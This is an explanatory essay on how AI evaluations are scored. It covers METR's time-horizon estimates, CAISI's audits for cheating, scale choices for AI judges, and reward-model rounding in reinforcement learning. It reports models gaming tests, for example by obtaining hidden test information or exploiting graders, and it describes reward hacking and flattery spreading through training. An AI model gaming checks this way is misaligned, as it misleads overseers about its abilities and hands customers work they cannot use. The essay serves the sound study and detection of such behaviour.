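In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues again found that the vast majority of popular tests use right-or-wrong marking, with no penalty for wrong answers. They mention one recent exception, a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

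Results on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's factual test, include a hallucination rate as well as accuracy. The blog Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. These can't both be shares of all the questions. If the 86% refers to the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on 6%. Its score would then be about +20 on a scale from −100 to 100 if each wrong answer had a penalty of one, and about −54 if the penalty were three.

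### One set of runs, three time horizons

Cheating creates a similar problem in tests of longer tasks, where a model writes and runs code over many steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises performance on such tasks as a *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The model attempts each task six times, METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure, and it then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The curve can be written as

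P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the chance of passing a task of length t, b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The same behaviour during training would be reward hacking.

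METR normally marks cheating as failure, but it also calculated results with those attempts discarded or counted as passes. A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose there are only one-hour and 16-hour tasks, and a model passes 80% of its attempts at the one-hour tasks. In 20 attempts at the 16-hour tasks, it passes eight honestly, passes four by cheating and fails eight.

| Treatment of cheating | Passes on 16-hour tasks in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
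|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as failure | 8 of 20 | 8.5 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 8 of 16 | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Marked as a pass | 12 of 20 | 50 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

Marking four of the 20 attempts differently changes the horizon in the example by a factor of six. If the model passes 60% of the longest tasks, its pass rate has dropped only 20 points, from 80%, between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, so the curve doesn't reach 50% until well beyond 16 hours. With 14 passes out of 20, the same calculation would give a horizon of about 1,250 hours, although no task in the example takes more than 16.

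Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Marking cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task as set, but it can understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have succeeded without cheating. Marking it as a pass gives credit for work that a customer often couldn't use. Discarding cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have passed them about as often as it passed its other attempts at similar tasks. That is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

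METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It regards all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and even the interval around the 11.3-hour figure extends well past that limit. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, relying on other test results OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

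Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the company's Claude Mythos. The other figure, over 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. A reader who saw only one figure could draw very different conclusions about the same runs, depending on which it was.

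METR's method also assumes that each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose at close to the rate METR assumes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. There are no results to test the relationship between length and difficulty beyond the longest tasks.

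### Finding the cheating

An evaluator must find cheating before choosing how to mark it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched for cheating in its past *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of what models did in each test. Hamin and Edelman, who described the work for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented the task.

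CAISI divides cheating into two categories. In *solution contamination*, the model gets access to information that improperly reveals the answer, for instance by finding it online. In *grader gaming*, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to score well without doing the intended task. CAISI reports the share of transcripts in which a model succeeded by cheating, and treats each share as a lower bound.

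| Test | What it covers | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security puzzles | 0.3% | none listed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Use of known security flaws | none listed | 4.8% |

At rates this low, someone reading a few transcripts at random would probably miss the problem. If 0.3% of transcripts contain successful cheating, reading 100 gives about a 26% chance of finding a case. At 4.8%, the chance is over 99%. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends a targeted audit, in which language models read the transcripts and people check the ones they flag.

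CAISI deliberately started with AI reviewers that flagged too much. It might ask them to report every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged transcripts, removed false alarms and refined the instructions. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several reviewers to reduce the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes and to find unclear rules, which showed up as disagreements. The reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

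People who read only flagged transcripts never see what the AI reviewers missed, which is also the drawback of reading only the answers flagged by the shop's filter. METR uses a similar process, in which language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people then check those attempts and decide the marks.

CAISI's advice on marking depends on how common the cheating is. If it is rare, evaluators can find the cases afterwards and discard them. If it affects many tasks, they might add an AI judge that fails any attempt that breaks the rules. Suppose a model passes half its attempts, and 0.3% of all its attempts are passes obtained by cheating. Its score is 50.0% if those count as passes, 49.7% if they count as failures and about 49.8% if the evaluator discards them, so the choice hardly matters. If the cheating rate is 4.8%, the three scores are 50.0%, 45.2%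 and 47.5%, which differ enough to change a ranking. A particular model may also cheat much more often than the average across CAISI's stored transcripts.

Preventing cheating avoids some of these decisions. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and on security tests it limits internet access to installing software packages and visiting approved websites. It also suggests removing files that reveal the answer, protecting the files used for scoring, and adding checks that the model can't see. But tighter restrictions can block legitimate methods. Human security researchers consult documentation, so a model that can't do so may score below what it could achieve in practice.

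Clearer instructions help too. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up answers on Cybench, and that one rule on CVE-Bench was broad enough to forbid reasonable research. It rewrote both sets of rules, and its AI reviewers then raised fewer false alarms. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The test's documentation didn't make the preferred setting clear, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that others had published.

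### What long tasks cost

Horizon estimates also depend on how the human attempts are marked. METR pays experts to try its tasks and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. This is expensive for long tasks. The current version of METR's test suite had 228 tasks when it was released in January (METR, 2026), 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. Three successful attempts at each of the other 26 would take experts at least 624 hours, not counting failed attempts.

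Leaving out failed human attempts also affects the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, probably because when people give up after many hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so these errors matter much more for one model's horizon than for the trend.

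More attempts at the same tasks would not help much. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed around a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. On about two thirds of these tasks, the second to sixth attempts therefore repeated the first result. Adding different tasks would be more informative. When METR increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number of long ones, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, mainly because of the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs.

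Automatic pass-or-fail marking saves money, but it restricts the tasks an evaluator can use. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. METR itself has found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of marking it with an algorithm.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. In one task the models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored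 them considered none useful. This kind of marking needs experts' time for every attempt, whereas an automatic test needs it mainly at the start.

Running the models has become more expensive too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the prices developers charge per token (a short piece of text) with records of how much text models processed and produced on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about five- to tenfold each year. But the cost of testing the best available model rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because newer models were often larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning.

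Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each test, so the exact rates are uncertain. But running SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimate, an evaluator with a fixed budget could afford only a third to an eighteenth as many attempts on the best model a year later. Even if every attempt were independent, the standard error of the score would be 1.7 to 4.2 times as large.

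## AI judges: yes or no, five points or a hundred

Evaluators often use an AI judge when no automatic test can mark an answer and experts cost too much. They then have to choose what kind of verdict it should give, and many choose by habit.

### What the judge receives

A typical prompt gives the judge some criteria, the question, the answer and an instruction about the form of the verdict. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) told judges to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and varied only the final instruction. One version asked for the single word ACCEPT or REJECT, another for a number from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and a third for a number from 0 (unusable) to 100 (flawless). Longer prompts may also describe what each score means and include sample answers with their scores. The judge writes its verdict as text, so it may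 not use every value on the scale or keep the steps between values equal.

Suppose people rate four of the shop's answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. A judge that rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5 never gives the same score as people, but it ranks the answers in the same order, so the shop could use it to pick the best one. A judge that gives every answer a 3 is consistent but can't separate any of them. Two judges that both reward length will agree with each other, even if they rarely agree with people. "Reliability" can mean agreement with people, the ability to separate answers, consistency, or agreement between judges, and the best scale for one of these may be poor for another.

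### Two studies of numeric scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twenty-five items came from each of six collections, whose tasks included judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, spotting toxic language and grading open-ended chat answers.

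Their main measure was the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)].

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being harsher than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. Raters who always give identical scores have an ICC of 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one rater is harsher than another. If people score three answers 2, 3 and 4 and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.67.

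The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average gap between the judge's score and the human score, ignoring its direction. In that example it is one point. Li and colleagues divided the MAE by the length of each scale to make the errors comparable across the three scales.

| Scale | ICC, average human score against average model score | MAE as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
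| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could give 3.65 out of 5 just as they could give 73 out of 100. The study therefore tests whether the range of numbers affects raters, but provides little evidence about the effect of the number of categories. Its 0–5 scale is not coarse in the sense used here.

The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small. The gap in ICC is 0.013, while an ICC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 150 items. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that, because all three scales used the same items. When the researchers reran two of the judges with different amounts of randomness in their answers, 0–5 usually came first but sometimes tied with 0–100 or fell slightly behind it.

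The poor result for 0–10 depends heavily on the six men, half of the human raters. They agreed with one another less on that scale than on the others, and their agreement with the models fell to 0.751. The six women's agreement with the models was 0.805, not far below their 0.831 on 0–5. With so few people in each group, one or two unusual raters could produce such a difference.

The task mattered far more than the scale. The best scale was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for the chat answers. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for the chat answers. The chat answers nevertheless had the lowest MAE of any task, at 8.5% of the scale. A judge can have a small average error and still miss the differences between answers, particularly when people give most of them similar scores.

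In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion about scales. They had people rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, both from 1 to 7, and averaged 10 or 15 ratings per sentence. They then combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales into 120 judge designs for each task. The table shows the average errors after conversion to the 1–7 scale.

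| Scale given to the judge | MAE, sentiment | MAE, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Across both tasks, the two finer scales had an average error about 0.11 points lower than the two coarser ones. If the −3 to 3 scale is excluded, that advantage shrinks to about 0.075. The advantage hardly changes for sentiment, but for toxicity it halves from 0.12 to 0.06.

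The −3 to 3 scale has as many values as the 1 to 7 scale, so resolution doesn't explain its extra error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges treated zero as "neutral". Harmless sentences belong at the bottom of a toxicity scale, so a judge that gives one 0 instead of −3 has in effect rated it 4 out of 7. Prompts that described each value reduced the problem.

Rounding could explain most of what remains. The human average for a sentence might be 3.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match. Rounding to whole numbers adds about 1/12 to the variance, as with the noisy scores out of 100 earlier. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, this would raise the MAE from the finer scales' 0.325 to about 0.40 for sentiment, and from 0.55 to about 0.60 for toxicity, close to the 1–7 scale's actual 0.41 and 0.61. So a finer scale lets a judge report its assessment more exactly, but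 there is little sign here that it improves the assessment.

This also helps reconcile the two studies. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so their raters didn't need to round, and 0–100 had no advantage over 0–5. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had to round on the seven-value scales, and finer scales helped slightly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test 0–10, which did worst in the other study, so their results can't be used to check that finding.

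The prompt and the number of models mattered at least as much as the scale. Replacing the shortest prompt with the longest reduced the average error from 0.53 to 0.43, while replacing the 1–7 scale with 0–100 reduced it from 0.51 to 0.43. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the judges' average deviation from the human ratings by more than a third.

The scale can also change which judge looks best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models for sentiment on the seven-value scales, but eighth to tenth on 0–100. An evaluator who picks a judge based on tests with one scale should therefore keep using that scale.

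### Unused levels and tied scores

An AI judge with 101 possible scores may use only a fraction of them. Gondara and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 questions. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used 33 to 37 different values, and 75% to 99.6% of its scores were multiples of five. One judge, a DeepSeek model, gave 70% of all answers a score of 45, 65, 75 or 85.

Even a count of 37 values overstates the resolution, because it treats a score given once like a score given thousands of times. A better measure is the *effective number of levels*,

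1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where each p is the share of answers that received a particular score. The sum in brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen answers have the same score. Ten equally common scores count as ten levels. If one of the ten scores takes 90% of the answers and the others share the rest equally, they count as only 1.2.

| Format | Effective levels | Questions where answers tied for the top score | Chosen answer was among the best by the reference scores |
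|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Across the three judges, a 0–100 scale gave two to three times as many effective levels as a 1–5 scale, although it has twenty times as many nominal levels.

Ties hardly matter when the shop averages the scores, but they matter when it uses them to choose between replies. Suppose its model drafts four replies to a customer and the shop sends the one with the highest score. If a yes/no judge accepts each draft with probability one half, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts exactly one is 4 × (1/2)⁴, or 25%. The other 75% of the time it accepts several drafts or none, and the shop has to pick at random among the tied drafts. The observed share of ties was only slightly higher than 75%.

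Random choices of this kind explain much of the last column. Picking an answer entirely at random would find one of the best ones 36% of the time. The reference scores came from GPT-4, an older AI model, so the column measures agreement with another AI judge, not people. When Gondara and colleagues trained models on the answers chosen in each format, the better selection brought no detectable gain.

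*Kendall's tau*, a common statistic for comparing two rankings, can understate the harm done by ties. It takes the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by a count of pairs. Tau-a divides by the number of all pairs, while tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Suppose the true order of three answers, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and a yes/no judge accepts only A and B. The judge orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3 and tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Yet someone using this judge to find the best answer, and choosing between the accepted answers at random, would pick A only half the time.

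In Gondara and colleagues' data, the yes/no format scored higher than both numeric scales on tau-b for two of the three judges, but it scored lowest on tau-a for all three. An evaluator who validates a judge with tau-b could therefore choose the format that is worst at selecting answers.

These results depend on taking each judge's single most likely verdict. If a program can read the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict, it can record "70% accept" for one answer and "90% accept" for another, so even a yes/no question yields a nearly continuous score. Averaging repeated runs has a similar effect, but each extra run costs money.

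### Comparing two answers at a time

An evaluator can also show the judge two answers and ask which is better. The judge then doesn't have to decide how good a 75 is, but comparison introduces a bias towards the first or second position. Gondara and colleagues measured this bias by running comparisons in both orders. They scored each verdict from +2, when the first answer was much better, to −2, when the second was. If q is the judge's preference for a particular answer and b is its preference for the first position, the verdict is q + b when that answer comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore b, and half the difference is q. A judge that gives +1 both times has b = 1 and q = 0, so it prefers the first position and has no preference between the answers.

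Two of the judges had a small bias towards the second position (b = −0.33). The third, Nemotron, had a strong bias towards the first (b = +0.89). When the researchers showed Nemotron the same answer twice, it called a tie only 42% of the time, compared with at least 96% for the others. They also had the judges compare every pair of answers to a question, always showing the earlier-listed answer first. When there were four answers, Nemotron's winner was the first on the list 67.5% of the time, although list order was almost unrelated to quality.

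Running each comparison in both orders cancels order bias if the bias stays the same, but it doubles the number of judgments. Four drafts make six pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve judgments, while scoring each draft separately takes four.

### Why fewer verdicts seem more reliable

Suppose two judges recognise the right verdict on the same 60% of answers and guess independently on the rest, choosing each possible verdict with equal probability. They will agree less often as the number of possible verdicts grows, even though their skill stays the same.

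| Possible verdicts | Agreement if both only guess | Agreement if both recognise 60% and guess the rest | Cohen's kappa in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 33% | 73% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 0.6 |
| 101 | 1% | 60% | 0.6 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 0 when the judges agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly.

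The best-known evidence in favour of yes/no verdicts comes from *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, about 26 per task, and both experts and AI judges decided whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy them. Agreement between the judges and the experts was 0.53 to 0.57 with three verdicts, and rose to 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the test better at telling reports apart.

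Their measure is the *macro F1 score*. For each verdict, it combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with how often it gave that verdict when the experts did. It then averages the results over the verdicts. A judge that guesses, but uses each verdict as often as the experts do, scores on average 1/3 with three verdicts and 1/2 with two. Merging two verdicts therefore raises a guessing judge's score by 17 points, and the observed gains were between 16 and 22.

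Chance doesn't explain the whole gain, however. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, agreement rose from roughly 0.3 to between 0.43 and 0.52. The judges matched the experts better on whether a report fully met a criterion than on how far it fell short. But Sharma and colleagues merged the verdicts after the judges gave them, so their result doesn't show that judges would do better if asked only for yes or no.

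Merging also lowered the scores of all three systems tested by six to eight points, but it did not change their ranking. Partial credit might still matter to a buyer who wants to know how much of a report is usable.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also found that most disagreements between judges involved the middle verdict. Six judges assessed plans in which a model calls a series of software tools, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on questions such as whether the plan chose the right tools. In 94% to 97% of disagreements between two judges, one gave 0.5 and the other gave 0 or 1. Removing the middle verdict wouldn't necessarily resolve these disagreements. If one judge gives 1 and the other, who would have given 0.5, has to choose between 0 and 1, they will either agree or differ by a full point.

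The same study shows how instructions can raise agreement. When judges could see the correct plan, pairs agreed on 79% of verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.42. Without it, they agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.56. But judges without the plan had instructions to start from full marks, so they gave full marks more often. Rearranging the formula for kappa puts chance agreement at about 64% with the plan and 83% without it. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to these instructions rather than to real consensus.

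On hard tasks without the correct plan, all six judges combined agreed with a rule-based scorer no more closely than the best single judge did, which suggests the judges were making the same mistakes. Averaging judges, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend, helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

Even a good kappa between AI judges doesn't establish that they are right. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) asked AI judges whether papers cited by biomedical research systems supported the claims they were cited for. Two judges from different companies had a kappa of 0.755 on a sample of 118 citations, but in a preliminary check their kappas with a human were only 0.29 and 0.51. The human was not an expert, so the judges may have been right more often than these figures suggest. But the judges also differed over the full set, where one found 15.9% of citations unsupported and the other 10.6%.

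### A yes/no verdict still has a threshold

A yes-or-no question leaves each judge to decide how good an answer must be to pass. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this kind of judging on 600 answers to difficult academic questions. The judges saw the correct answer and marked whether the model's answer matched it. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, but the labels used to measure it came partly from the judges' own majority vote, so the figure is probably too high.

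Judges with similar accuracy made opposite errors. On questions where at least 90% of the designs, but not all, agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers and GPT-5.5 only by failing correct ones. The answers came from another Gemini model, so a preference for its own family may have contributed to Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors. The share of all errors that were wrong answers passed as correct also differed by prompt, from 81% with the shortest to 52% with the longest. The longest prompt also told judges to fail an answer for a single critical error, even if the final result looked plausible, which may explain part of the difference.

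Passing a reply that invents a legal right could be expensive for the shop, whereas failing a sound reply may only mean that a person has to read it. The accuracy figure counts both errors equally, so the shop would need to see the rate of each before choosing a judge.

### Splitting one score into a checklist

A checklist divides a broad judgment into smaller ones. Jeong used checklists for unsolved biomedical questions, which have no correct answer to compare with. A strong model drafted five to eight criteria for each question, and Jeong froze them so that every judge applied the same ones. For a question about whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, an answer had to mention a particular biological mechanism, acknowledge that no such treatment had entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid claiming that one was proven.

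Each criterion has a weight w from 1 to 3 and a verdict v of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). To score an answer, add up w × v for all the criteria, then divide the total by the sum of the weights. If criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 are met, partly met and not met, respectively, the score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67.

Jeong compared this with asking judges to score a few general qualities on a continuous scale. The Spearman correlation between judges was 0.35 with the general qualities and 0.82 with the fixed criteria. A correlation of 1 means two judges put the answers in the same order, and one near 0 means their orders are unrelated. Jeong attributes the gain to fixing the criteria in advance. It can't come from removing a middle verdict, because every criterion allowed partial credit.

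Fixed criteria make judges agree partly by narrowing what they look at. If a checklist omits a serious error, every judge that follows it may ignore that error, and the judges will still largely agree. As in Wang and Huang's model, more detailed verdicts wouldn't make up for the omission. Jeong has not yet compared the checklist scores with medical experts' scores.

The wording of the criteria matters as well. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement with experts by one to four points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points, probably because the rewriting changed their meaning. Verma and colleagues found that asking for a separate score on each of their four criteria, instead of a free-form assessment, brought judges 5 to 6.5 points closer to the rule-based scorer in one combination of judge and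 tested model. In a second combination the gain was smaller, and on hard tasks there was a slight loss.

### Matching the format to the use

The shop could use either a 1–7 or a 0–100 scale to track the average quality of its 10,000 daily answers. If the scores have a standard deviation of about one point, rounding them to whole points on a 1–7 scale would raise the standard error of a day's average only from 0.0100 to about 0.0104 points. But the shop should keep the same scale throughout the contract. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, changing the scale alone moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points out of 7, which could easily look like a change in the vendor's model.

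A system that chooses the best of several drafts needs a score that produces few ties. A 0–100 scale takes the least work. When the top two scores are close, the system could compare those drafts in both orders, which takes only two more judgments. A checklist also works, because six equally weighted yes/no criteria give seven possible totals, about as many levels as the judges effectively used on the 0–100 scale.

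Yes/no verdicts suit rules with a clear boundary, such as whether a reply promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids. If an answer can partly meet a criterion, the shop should give the judge a "partly met" option and store that verdict. It can merge the categories later, as Sharma and colleagues did.

Checklists are most useful for long reports, provided someone has the time to write them. Sharma and colleagues' benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours for each of its 101 tasks. That may be worthwhile for a test that many developers will reuse. The shop couldn't write a checklist for every customer's question, but it could write a short one for refunds and another for deliveries, and apply them to thousands of answers a day.

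## Training rewards: rounding the score and rechecking some answers

The shop's vendor might also use scores to improve its model by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical *reward* for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. Many current methods compare a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four replies to one customer and an automatic scorer gives them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6, so training makes replies like the first more likely and replies like the last less likely, and has little effect on the other two. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. GRPO, a widely used method, usually also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

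Reward hacking can spread through the same process without any planning by the model. If one answer in a hundred happens to earn an above-average reward without helping the customer, training reinforces it. Later groups then contain more answers like it, and training reinforces those too. A developer can try to prevent this by rounding the rewards, so that small differences between answers no longer count, or by rechecking some answers with a better test.

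### Different scores for equally good answers

When no program can mark an answer, developers often use a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's preferences to predict how good an answer is, usually as a continuous score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model *oversensitive* when it gives different scores to equally good answers. For example, they asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several right answers. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the two men who won the doubles together −15.4 and −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8.

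Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties separately. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Both measures count a score gap smaller than a set tolerance as a tie. Most tests of reward models measure only discriminative ability, and the best models agree with human preferences 94% of the time on one popular test.

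Training can magnify a meaningless difference in scores. If four equally good replies score 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the first reply an advantage of 1.22. A reply that scores 9 in a group with 7, 7 and 5 gets the same advantage. Random differences would partly cancel over many groups, but a reward model that gives slightly higher scores to cautious wording will do so in group after group, and the model in training can learn to write that way. Wang and Huang explain flattery by AI models in a similar way. If the people whose preferences train the reward model can't tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, its scores give too much weight to pleasing the user.

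Viswanathan and colleagues prove that rounding can solve the problem in a simple case. Suppose every answer is either bad (worth 0) or good (worth 1), and the reward model adds an error between −0.5 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. Bad answers score below 0.5 and good ones above it, so the better answer always wins, but two good answers almost never get the same score. With a tolerance of ε, the two measures are

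discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2 and specificity = ε(2 − ε).

Their average is highest, at 5/6, when ε is 2/3 and the two values are 7/9 and 8/9. Rounding every score to 0 or 1, with a cutoff of 0.5, raises both to 100%.

A badly placed cut would do harm, however. With the cut at 1, half the good answers would get the same reward as the bad ones, and the rewards for two good answers would differ by a full step half the time. The theorem shows that a perfect cut exists in this case but gives no method for finding one for a real reward model. When errors follow a bell curve, rounding at the best cut still beats the raw score on the average of the two measures, but no cut separates good from bad perfectly.

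### Grouping the scores

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore let the step size depend on how uncertain the reward model is about each answer. For every group of answers, their method works as follows:

1. Score each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units each time, and measure how much its score varies.
2. For each pair of answers, estimate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount.
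3. Put answers in the same cluster only if this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair in it.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use consecutive whole numbers as the rewards.

For Skywork V1, the method put answers in the same cluster if their scores had at least an 80% chance of being within 10 points of each other. Suppose four answers score 12, 9, −3 and −5, and each score has a standard deviation of 3. The chance is about 95% for the first two answers and 97% for the last two, but only 32% for the answers scoring 9 and −3, so the method forms two clusters. Before rounding, the first answer has an advantage of 8.75 and the second 5.75. After rounding, their advantages are equal, so training no longer favors whatever made the first answer score higher.

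The researchers tried the method with four reward models on questions that have several right answers.

| Treatment of the scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 35–45% |
| Two levels, cut at the group's median | 66–68% | 59–60% |
| Clusters | 83–97% | 50–79% |

Splitting every group at its median puts half the answers in each level, regardless of quality, and loses much of the reward model's ability to separate good from bad. Clustering loses less, although three of the four reward models still gave different scores to the answers in nearly half of the equally good pairs. Clustering also lowers accuracy on the benchmark's usual measure, which requires every right answer to outscore every wrong one. Skywork V1's accuracy fell from 99% to 74.5%, since a single tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as a failure. Averaging the four scores without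 clustering them did not consistently improve results, as expected if the unwanted differences are systematic.

The training experiments used reward models built with a known flaw. Most of the preference pairs rewarded following instructions, but 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the raw scores from the 20% version got better at following instructions and then worse, while hedging more and more. Its answer to a riddle went from "most likely a Casino" to text with "possibly" in almost every clause. With clustered rewards, it hedged less and settled on a plain answer. Limiting extreme scores worked well with the 10% version but failed badly with the 20% version.

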